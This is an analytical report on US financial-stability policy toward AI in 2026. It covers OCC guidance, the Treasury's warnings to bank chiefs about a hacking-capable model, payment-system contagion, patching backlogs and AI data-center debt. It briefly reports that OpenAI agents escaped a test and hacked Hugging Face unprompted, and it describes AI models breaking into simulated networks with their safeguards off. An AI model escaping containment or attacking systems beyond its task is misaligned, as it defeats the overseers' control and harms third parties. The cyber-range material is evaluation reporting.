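The OCC treats some established model risk principles as useful for generative AI but lets examiners adapt them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scope and frequency of checks could depend on how fast a system changes, whether its outputs vary, and whether a vendor keeps updating it. Banks may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. These points address some of the problems with the language model in the fraud example, but the validator still has to decide how much variation is too much.

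Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Any sensible bank will do so anyway, because its examiner may use the framework. It gives banks some of the clarity they asked for, but they cannot rely on it if an examiner disagrees with them.

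### Can caution be a stability risk?

When the roundtables ended, Skinner said that old rules can discourage firms from trying new technology, and that their hesitation can itself become "a source of financial stability risk". Six months earlier, at a panel discussion in Singapore, Barr had said he feared the United States would overcorrect and "lower our guardrails", exposing itself to too much risk (Bloomberg Law, *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI*, 2025).

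The Council's test for a stability risk depends on whether the harm can spread. Skinner's claim meets that test most easily in defense against hackers. If attackers use AI to find flaws in widely used software while banks still search for them by hand, one attack could hit many banks before any of them had fixed the problem. Participants in the May roundtable said it was unclear how regulators would treat AI tools for cybersecurity. If that uncertainty delays such tools, removing it would make the system safer.

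For most other uses the claim is much weaker. A bank that writes its credit memos slowly has higher costs and may lose customers to faster rivals over ten years, but slow memos do not cause a bank run. In December 2025 the OCC made the narrower claim that too little investment in technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The Treasury extends this claim to the whole financial system without showing how the harm would spread.

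Fraud falls in between, because losses from scams can be large but usually come in many small amounts. They would threaten the system only if they occurred at the same time, and wider use of a single fraud filter would make that more likely.

In the same speech, Barr said that central banks should adopt AI faster in their own work, but he was concerned about core functions such as credit, fraud detection and trading. Changes since then partly support that concern. The agencies have said that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from their model guidance, narrowed the guidance to the largest banks, and not replaced it for generative AI. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also asked regulators to scrap recent limits on when examiners can criticize banks, because of AI-related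 risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that attorneys general want Congress to reverse the agencies' approach to AI agents.

Several points count against Barr's argument. The legal duty to operate safely has not changed, and examiners now ask more questions about AI than they did when he spoke. Requiring a community bank to revalidate a harmless spreadsheet model every year protects nobody. The 2011 guidance also offered little protection against AI risk to lose, because it predates modern language models. A bank that followed it to the letter could still have bought one that it did not understand.

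Neither side has much evidence. The Treasury's readouts give no example of a bank that got into trouble because a rule kept it from using AI, and Barr's speech gives none of a bank harmed by using it. I give more weight to Barr's worry for tools that approve loans or block payments, and to Skinner's for tools that defend a bank's own systems, where delay helps the attacker.

The April guidance did little for either of them. It relaxed the checks on conventional models, which banks already knew how to validate, and gave no advice on generative AI, which banks were said to be reluctant to use. A bank that held off using a language model in March because it didn't know how an examiner would judge the testing still didn't know in May. The Council issued neither the questions that state examiners received in September nor the framework that the OCC's examiners received in November.

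## AI-assisted hacking, payment systems and the September 2026 hearing

In February, Bessent told both committees in general terms that AI gave hostile governments and independent hackers new tools. On 7 April, he called the heads of some of the largest US banks to the Treasury to warn them about a specific AI model.

### The model Anthropic held back

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the same day but declined to release to the public. Anthropic's internal tests had found that Mythos could discover more hidden software flaws, and find them faster, than any existing tool or human effort, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*.

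Anthropic also said that Mythos could exploit the flaws it found in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). Exploiting a flaw means writing code that uses it to steal data or take control of a machine, which has traditionally taken skilled people a lot of time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hacker's website could read data from another site open in the victim's browser, such as a bank's. None of the examples involved a bank's own systems.

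Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. The members, which included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, were to find and fix flaws in important software before anyone else built a similar model. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks* reports that the program included more than 40 additional infrastructure organizations. Anthropic expected a rival to catch up within 18 months, which would end the defenders' head start.

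### The meeting with the bank chiefs

Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held the 7 April meeting at the Treasury's headquarters. According to Bloomberg, the chief executives they summoned included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group, so Bessent could gather them at short notice.

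The details come from anonymous sources, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Hassett said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" to make sure the bankers knew about them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). There is no public record of any instruction to the banks or commitment from them. The Treasury then asked Anthropic for access to Mythos so it could look for flaws.

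Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was systemic. Without him, bankers might have suspected a political motive, because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Bank of Canada met with large Canadian banks that Friday to discuss the same model.

In an interview in early May, Bessent called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed at the time, Fox News reported. But when the interviewer asked whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he answered, "You should." PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* noted that he did not mention any specific measure that banks or the government had taken.

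### Why the banks were afraid for payments

The banks warned that advanced AI models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack, including the systems the Federal Reserve runs for sending money between banks, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. This was a larger fear for them than stolen account details. People familiar with the talks told Mueller that the warnings led Bessent to seek a more active role in AI policy.

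The most important of these systems is Fedwire. A bank with an account at the Federal Reserve sends an instruction, and the Federal Reserve immediately moves the money to another bank's account. In the first quarter of 2026, Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, or about 887,000 transfers and $4.6 trillion per business day. The Treasury also uses Fedwire for its own payments.

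Private alternatives cannot handle all the transactions, and CHIPS, a private network for large payments with 42 participating banks, relies on Fedwire for its funding, an executive at its operator told The Green Sheet. Banks, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had therefore worked for years on other ways to move money in an outage, and Mythos made that work more urgent.

Mueller's account of Bessent's motives relies on unnamed sources, and the Treasury did not comment, but the account fits Bessent's public remarks. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that he thought about AI every day because of the financial system, and called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

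### The government steps into model releases

By late May, Bessent had privately expressed alarm about slow progress on AI policy and complained that a senior White House cyber official was not acting quickly enough, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). That week the White House again delayed an executive order on the subject.

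President Trump issued the order on 2 June. A Senate Banking Committee letter gives its title as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. It also put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. Mueller credits Bessent with helping to shape the order and steering the administration away from a hands-off approach. According to FedScoop, Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" and that he had brought executives from the AI labs together with leaders of the largest banks.

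The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Bessent's role in the order is fairly well documented, but any role he had in the export controls is not.

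It is hard to tell how well the framework protects banks, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). A bank cannot look up whether the government tested a new model for attacks on payment software.

### How an attack becomes a stability problem

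A simplified example shows why a payments outage can spread. Four banks, A, B, C and D, each start the day with $2 billion in their accounts at the Federal Reserve. A owes B $10 billion, and B owes C, C owes D and D owes A the same amount. On a normal day, each bank pays out $2 billion, receives $2 billion, and repeats this four more times. The banks can settle $40 billion of payments with $8 billion of cash because each one reuses the money it receives.

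One morning, hackers disable Bank A's payment software. A can still receive money but cannot send any.

| Bank | Owes ($ billion) | Pays if A cannot send | Pays if B also holds its cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 6 |

B can pay only the $2 billion it started with. C adds its own $2 billion and pays $4 billion, and D pays $6 billion. After that, all $8 billion is stuck at Bank A. The hackers attacked only one bank, but the other three have failed to make $18 billion in payments.

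The last column shows what happens when a bank hoards liquidity, holding on to cash it could use to pay others. B's treasurer notices that nothing has arrived from A and decides to keep the $2 billion in case of an emergency. This is sensible for B, but it halves the payments the four banks make. If C and D do the same, payments stop altogether.

An attack that stops payments can damage confidence in banks, because customers cannot easily tell a bank with a software failure from one that has run out of money. Customers whose wages or house purchases do not go through may withdraw their deposits, including from banks that were not hacked. An attack that caused such withdrawals could meet the Council's test for a stability risk.

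The example leaves out the main defenses. Real banks can hold more cash relative to their payments, and the Federal Reserve can lend to B, C and D and keep Fedwire open later. These measures work well if the fault is at one bank, but much less well if Fedwire itself has failed, because B would struggle to send the money it borrowed.

An attack that alters records could be worse than one that stops a payment system. After an outage, banks restart and send the delayed payments. If hackers have changed balances without anyone noticing, the banks first have to work out which records are correct, and their backups may contain the same errors.

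Something like the first stage of the example has already happened. During a cyberattack that lasted several days, a large technology provider took its computers offline to limit the damage. Banks that relied on it lost their usual way of sending Fedwire payments and had to use slower manual methods. Other banks received less money than they expected, but they drew on their reserves or borrowed, and the problem did not become a wider crisis.

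### One supplier, many banks

In that case the hackers reached many banks at once through a third-party service provider, an outside company on which financial institutions depend, without having to break into any bank. In the four-bank example, C could borrow from another healthy bank while it waited for B's money. But if the same supplier ran payment software for all four banks, an attack on that supplier would leave C with no healthy bank to borrow from.

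Such dependence is common. In a 3 June letter to Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren quoted a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2025. It found that nearly all large financial institutions shared many critical services from cloud and cybersecurity companies, "creating concentrated systemic risk". Warren also cited an estimate that outside vendors were responsible for 30% of data breaches across all industries in 2025. The Treasury's January 2025 plan for the financial sector, which predates Bessent's arrival, warned that shared vendors and software could lead to cascading failures, according to CryptoSlate.

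A big cloud company can afford better security than most community banks. Moving to a shared cloud provider may well reduce the number of successful attacks on small banks, but the attacks that do succeed could be far larger.

A software supplier can disrupt banks even without a cyberattack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

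### How good AI has become at hacking

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos sound impressive, so outside evidence matters. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This partly contradicts the early coverage, which emphasized the thousands of flaws Mythos had discovered.

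Tests of later models have settled much of the argument about whether the danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and asks AI models to break into them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

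The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A large bank has staff who watch for intruders and can cut off a machine that behaves oddly. The result therefore does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over JPMorgan.

It does show that attempts have become cheap. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker with $100,000 could pay for almost 600 attempts. The attacker would still profit even if most banks fought off most of them. Criminals would first have to get around the safeguards or obtain a model without any, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated that models anyone can download were only about half a year behind the leaders. On that estimate, a model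 capable of something like the December result could be available without effective safeguards by mid-2027.

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

### Can banks repair their software fast enough?

The same models can also help defenders. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell argued after the April meeting that Mythos and similar models create significant opportunities to strengthen defenses and write more secure software. Defenders also have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. A bank's supplier, for example, can fix a flaw before the software reaches the bank.

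After someone finds a flaw in software already in use, the software's maker has to write a fix. The bank then tests the fix on a copy of its systems, chooses a time when few customers are making payments, and installs it. The bank can speed this up, but if it skips the testing, it risks causing a failure like CrowdStrike's.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out how to attack anyone who has not installed it. For example, if attackers needed 40 days to do this and a bank installed the fix in 30, the bank would be protected ten days before they were ready. If an AI model cut the attackers' time to two days, the bank would be exposed for 28 days. Even if the bank used AI to install the fix in 15 days, it would still be exposed for 13.

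The figures from 2026 suggest that AI is finding software flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone, but the backlog is clearly large.

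Microsoft fixed over 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported that the total for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of flaws. Because the total doubled while that share held steady, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026.

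Defenders may gain the advantage over several years, as AI removes old mistakes from important software and makes fewer new ones. Until then, attackers probably have the advantage, especially over small banks. A bank like JPMorgan can test new models and employ people to act on the results, while a community bank mostly has to wait for its suppliers to fix problems.

### What examiners can demand

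Supervisors could shorten that wait by pressing slow banks to fix known weaknesses. In her June letter, Warren argues that the administration was making this harder. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice. By her account, the proposal would let examiners act on a cyber weakness only if it was "likely" to materially harm the bank's finances, not if such harm was merely "possible" or "plausible".

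Warren is right that this standard works poorly for hacking. Suppose 500 banks use the same payment program, and there is a 10% chance that somebody exploits a flaw in it this year. Harm is not "likely" at any one bank, so on a strict reading examiners could not make any of them act. But an attack could harm all 500 at once, and a standard applied to one bank at a time misses that risk, which matters most for financial stability.

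The agencies' reason for the change resembled Bessent's complaint about supervision before the 2023 failures. A bank that has to answer hundreds of trivial findings may neglect the serious ones, and a narrower definition could help with that. The agencies could keep the narrower definition but make an exception for weaknesses that many banks share.

Warren also objected to staff cuts at the government's main cybersecurity agency, which had lost almost a third of its workforce. The agency scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and gives the banks confidential feedback. In the letter, she asked Bessent whether the Treasury had analyzed the effect of the cuts and what it was doing about banks' reliance on the same vendors, an issue Lawler had also asked about in February.

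### The hearing of 15 September

Bessent returned to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, this time for the Treasury Secretary's annual testimony on the international financial system (Legis1) rather than the Council's annual report. The hearing took place during a global sell-off of government bonds, but AI dominated it. Both Democrats and Republicans raised concerns about AI, according to Williams (2026) in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*. In February, the loudest exchanges had been about inflation and the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments, as the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Bessent testifies on U.S. financial stability in House hearing* (2026) reported.

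The timing helps explain the change. The hearing came less than two months after the Hugging Face attack and seven weeks before the midterm elections. Five days before the hearing, Fortune had reported that a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

Bessent's best-documented answers were about competition with China. He described Mythos as a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He also told members that Chinese companies "distill" American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' outputs, and that the United States needed more open-source models to compete (Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

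That advice is hard to reconcile with Bessent's concern about hacking. Anthropic could keep Mythos away from criminals in April because the model ran only on computers the company controlled. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, neither the developer nor the Commerce Department can take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. Open models do have one advantage for banks, which can run them on their own machines to search for flaws without showing their code to an outside supplier. Whether that outweighs the help to attackers depends on how capable the model is, and Bessent did not specify a capability limit when he summarized the case for open models.

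### Liability and "alarmism"

After the hearing, Bessent told CNBC on 21 September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". On 22 September, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that he was a candidate to run the administration's AI policy.

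His refusal is sound, because a company that has to pay for the damage its models do has a good reason to secure them. But it doesn't address the best-known requests from the labs that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down and wanted government support to make safety standards legally binding. A company can be both regulated and liable, as banks are.

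Liability also offers little protection against the kind of attack the banks feared. It applies only after the harm is done, and only up to what the company can pay, which could be far less than the cost of a day without Fedwire. If criminals carried out the attack, the victims might never prove which model the criminals had used.

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower work on the most advanced models. In an Axios interview published on 3 October, Bessent responded to the warnings: "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership" (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). When the interviewer brought up executives who wanted regulation, he replied: "Well, then they should slow down." But he conceded that "we have to be prepared for every occasion" (International Business Times, *Treasury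 Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

"Without solutions" is unfair to Amodei, who had proposed binding standards, though Bessent may think them a bad solution. Bessent also did not explain how the labs could slow down and still keep their lead over China. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted a common rule. If all the American labs slowed down together, China would catch up. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that Bessent had called this America's "biggest risk" on AI in June, and in the Axios interview he again said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese".

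He was more practical about accidents and criminals. In May he said the United States and China would set up a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In September he discussed rogue AI agents and AI-assisted cyberattacks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. By October, Stan reported, the administration planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Fast warning could matter a great deal to banks because an attack that begins in one country's payment system may reach another's within hours. However, Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

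### What had changed since February

Bessent's involvement had changed most since February, when he answered questions about hackers without naming a model or announcing any action. By October he had warned bank chiefs about a specific model, helped to write an executive order and gained a cyber clearinghouse for the Treasury. The government had also shown that it could take a model off the market, a way to protect banks that nobody had raised with him in February.

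Bessent's view of regulation had become clearer and less favorable to new rules. In February he had offered to work with Congress to keep the law current with the technology. In October he responded to executives who asked for regulation by telling them to slow down on their own. He was now applying to AI companies the preference for private fixes he had stated for finance in February.

Banks' legal obligations had changed little. Neither the April meeting nor the June order is known to have required a bank to install fixes faster, test a backup for Fedwire or reduce its dependence on a shared supplier, and the Council had issued no recommendation on any of these measures. Bessent treated AI-assisted hacking as a danger to the whole financial system, but in late October he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" economic risks, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses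 AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026).

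## Borrowing and share prices in the AI boom

Bessent dismissed "systemic" risks from the AI boom on 21 October 2026, during a worldwide fall in technology shares. Investors feared that companies were spending too much on AI. Ruberry reported that Meta's shares plunged that week after its free cash flow (the cash left after paying for investments) turned negative.

Such a slump can hurt banks that have lent to AI companies, or to funds that lent to those companies. The Council's 2025 report covered this danger in one sentence, but the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026 has a section on debt in the data-center buildout. None of the previous five editions had one, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

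### The survey of market professionals

Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask a small group of people in the markets about risks to financial stability. In September and October 2026 they asked 23 people at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms. They asked about shocks over the next 12 to 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The table converts the percentages in International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) into numbers of people.

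| Risk | Spring 2026 (20 people) | Autumn 2026 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 (50%) | 20 (87%) |
| A fall in risky assets such as shares | 7 (35%) | 12 (52%) |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 4 (20%) | 11 (48%) |
| Cyberattacks | 4 (20%) | 10 (43%) |
| Government debt | 6 (30%) | 10 (43%) |

In the survey published in November 2025, only 30% had named AI (WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025)).

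The rise since spring is too big to be explained by one or two odd answers. If the New York Fed had picked both groups at random and opinion had not changed, a gap this wide would appear only about one time in 50. But the groups were drawn from the bank's regular sort of market contacts, who may talk to each other and read the same research. They also named these five risks more often in the autumn, about 2.7 times per person compared with 1.6 in the spring, so part of AI's rise may reflect people listing more risks.

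The 87% also combines several different fears. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, complex financing, and an earnings slowdown that drags down the whole stock market. The figure doesn't separate people who worry only about hackers from those who worry only about data-center loans.

The percentage also doesn't measure how likely a shock is or how much damage it would do. Respondents thought cyberattacks and government debt could have the worst consequences, although fewer than half named either one, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

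The survey is best read as a measure of mood, and the Federal Reserve says the results do not represent its views. A widely recognized risk may do less damage because investors have time to sell or insure themselves. But if 20 of 23 professionals are watching for the same bad news, many may sell on the day it comes.

### How much the companies have borrowed and promised

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the $130 billion they issued in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default) from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Federal Reserve puts the outstanding publicly issued debt at more than $1.1 trillion, but it cannot give a full total because private lenders have also made large loans, which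 are harder to track.

The companies are borrowing because they have started to spend more than they earn. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet was about $97 billion in 2020 and over four times as much in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Chip makers, by contrast, still pay for their expansion out of their own earnings, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

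Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build and rent out data centers, do not record most of their commitments as debt on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve looked at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, which together have roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt. They have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase contracts.

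The total is more than $3 trillion, and it is easy to misread. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated it from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Commitment | Amount | When the company has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | $1.14 trillion | Every year, once the building is ready |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | On delivery, or in some cases even if it no longer wants the goods |
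| Guarantees for other companies | $0.115 trillion | Only if another company fails to pay or an asset loses too much value |

Guarantees are only about 4% of the total. The rest is mostly rent and supplies that the seven companies expect to use. The figures are also undiscounted, so a $1 billion payment due in 15 years counts in full, although about $480 million invested today at 5% would cover it. The Federal Reserve warns that the total is not directly comparable with debt.

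Even so, the leases and contracts matter, because a company that has signed a 15-year lease cannot cut that cost when its customers disappear. In August, after the date of these filings, Nvidia signed a guarantee worth up to $105 billion, which nearly doubles total guarantees to $220 billion.

Investors can miss such promises because of the accounting rules. Meta rents a campus in Louisiana and has guaranteed the buildings' value at the end of the lease. It has recorded no liability because it considers a payment "not probable". That judgment may well be correct, but payments of this kind become probable for many companies at the same time.

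### A $10 billion data center

The Federal Reserve's report describes two common forms of the circular financing that Bill Foster asked Bessent about in February. In the first, chip designers guarantee the resale value of their chips so that smaller AI companies can borrow to buy them. In the second, chip designers and hyperscalers buy shares in the companies they do business with.

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds a data center for $10 billion. A chip designer puts in $2 billion as equity, so it owns the project and takes the first losses. Lenders provide the other $8 billion, and a hyperscaler that wants the computing power guarantees their loan. Then demand for AI falls short of expectations, and the data center is worth only $4 billion. The developer cannot repay the loan, so the lenders sell the building.

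| Loss ($ billion) | No guarantee | Guarantee paid in full | Hyperscaler can pay only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lenders | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Hyperscaler | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The total loss is $6 billion with or without the guarantee. The chip designer loses its $2 billion in either case. The lenders get back only $4 billion of their $8 billion without the guarantee, but with it the hyperscaler pays them the rest.

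Moving the loss to a hyperscaler can be useful, because a company with large profits can absorb $4 billion more easily than a small lender can. The Federal Reserve accepts that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn". But the guarantee also makes lenders care mainly about the hyperscaler's credit, so they have less reason to ask whether anyone needs the data center. As a result, they will lend to weaker projects and at lower rates.

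The third column shows the dangerous case. Suppose the hyperscaler has guaranteed 20 data centers like this. If one fails because of a local power shortage, the hyperscaler pays $4 billion and carries on. If AI demand falls everywhere, all 20 fail, and it owes $80 billion in a year when its own cloud business is also doing badly. It is then less able to honor the guarantees, just when lenders to all 20 data centers are relying on them.

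Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee covers a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and where OpenAI will pay rent. Nvidia has to pay if specified tenants become insolvent or default. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, there would probably be little demand for new AI chips either, so Nvidia could have to pay when its own sales were weak.

### Why share prices could fall further

The financing in the example is also circular. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so the developer might spend $6 billion of its $10 billion on the chip designer's chips. The designer would report $6 billion in sales, but a third of that would be its own $2 billion coming back.

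If the company makes a profit of $3 billion on the chips, it is still $1 billion ahead after losing its whole stake, so the investment looks quite sensible. But if investors expect the same profit every year and value the company at 25 times its profits, this one customer accounts for $75 billion of its market value. When the orders stop, shareholders could lose most of that, about twelve times the combined loss on the building.

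The European Central Bank (ECB) writes in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that current share prices depend on very ambitious expectations for earnings. It therefore matters whether the demand is real, and the ECB writes that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Circular deals make sales a worse guide to what customers would buy with their own money, though the deals are not fraudulent and a supplier that invests in a good customer may be making a sound bet.

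Share prices were still high in November. US prices were higher than usual relative to earnings, and investors were accepting an unusually small extra return for holding shares instead of safe bonds. However, prices had fallen relative to expected earnings over the past year, because earnings forecasts had risen faster than prices. If those forecasts are right, the market looks less expensive than a year ago, but it also looks more vulnerable to earnings falling short of them.

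### How the losses would reach banks and households

A fall in share prices hurts shareholders, but it cannot bankrupt those who have not borrowed. Losses can spread to lenders when the people who bear them have borrowed.

Suppose the lender to the data center that has no guarantee is a private credit fund, which makes loans that would once have come from a bank. The fund raised $3 billion from investors and borrowed $5 billion from banks to make its $8 billion loan. If the fund gets only $4 billion back, the investors lose all $3 billion, and the banks, which may not have known about the data center, lose $1 billion.

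The Federal Reserve found that the largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-center developers, the separate companies that own AI projects, private credit vehicles and utilities. The risk varies widely across these borrowers, since a credit line to Microsoft is much safer than a loan to a new developer. A 5% loss on the total would be about $50 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital after more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses, so they could probably survive an AI slump if nothing else went wrong. It would be harder if a recession caused losses on mortgages and credit cards at the same time.

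Life insurers hold some of the riskier slices of data-center debt. They can usually wait for a loan to recover because customers rarely cash in their policies all at once. But the largest life insurers have a lot of debt by historical standards relative to their own funds, which makes them less able to absorb losses.

High-yield bond funds, business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) and other private lenders also hold the riskier slices. Some of these funds were already under strain. The prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans at whatever price it can get, but they can also make investors in other funds nervous.

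Hedge funds may be the fastest way for a fall in AI shares to spread to markets that have nothing to do with AI. Their borrowing was at its highest level since records began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it. If AI shares fall, a fund that bought them with borrowed money may have to sell government bonds to raise cash.

Most of these chains end with households, which own shares, pensions, mutual funds and insurance policies. Households also depend on AI spending for jobs, because it has been one of the main sources of US growth this year. *聯儲局調查*, in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), summarizes the Federal Reserve's account of a downturn in which an unexpected fall in earnings could bring down the market, tighten credit and cut investment, slowing the economy. Workers could lose their jobs in such a downturn even if they own no AI shares.

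The campaign group AI Now Institute wants the government to keep pension funds out of speculative data-center securities. Its *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* suggests that regulators might force the funds to sell what they already hold. A limit on new purchases has some merit because these deals are hard to value. Forced sales seem like a bad idea because many pension funds would sell the same securities at once, which could start the slump the group wants to protect them from.

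### Is this the telecom boom again?

The Federal Reserve compares the data-center buildout with the broadband buildout of the late 1990s, and expects that investment may soon run at a faster pace than it did then. Lending by suppliers to their customers is another similarity. During the broadband boom, equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to the telephone companies that bought their equipment, and wrote off much of that debt when those customers failed.

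The main difference is that the hyperscalers had profitable businesses before the boom began. Many of the telecom companies had little income and borrowed from the start, while the hyperscalers could pay for most of their data centers out of cash flow until this year. That strength is changing faster than the other differences between the two groups.

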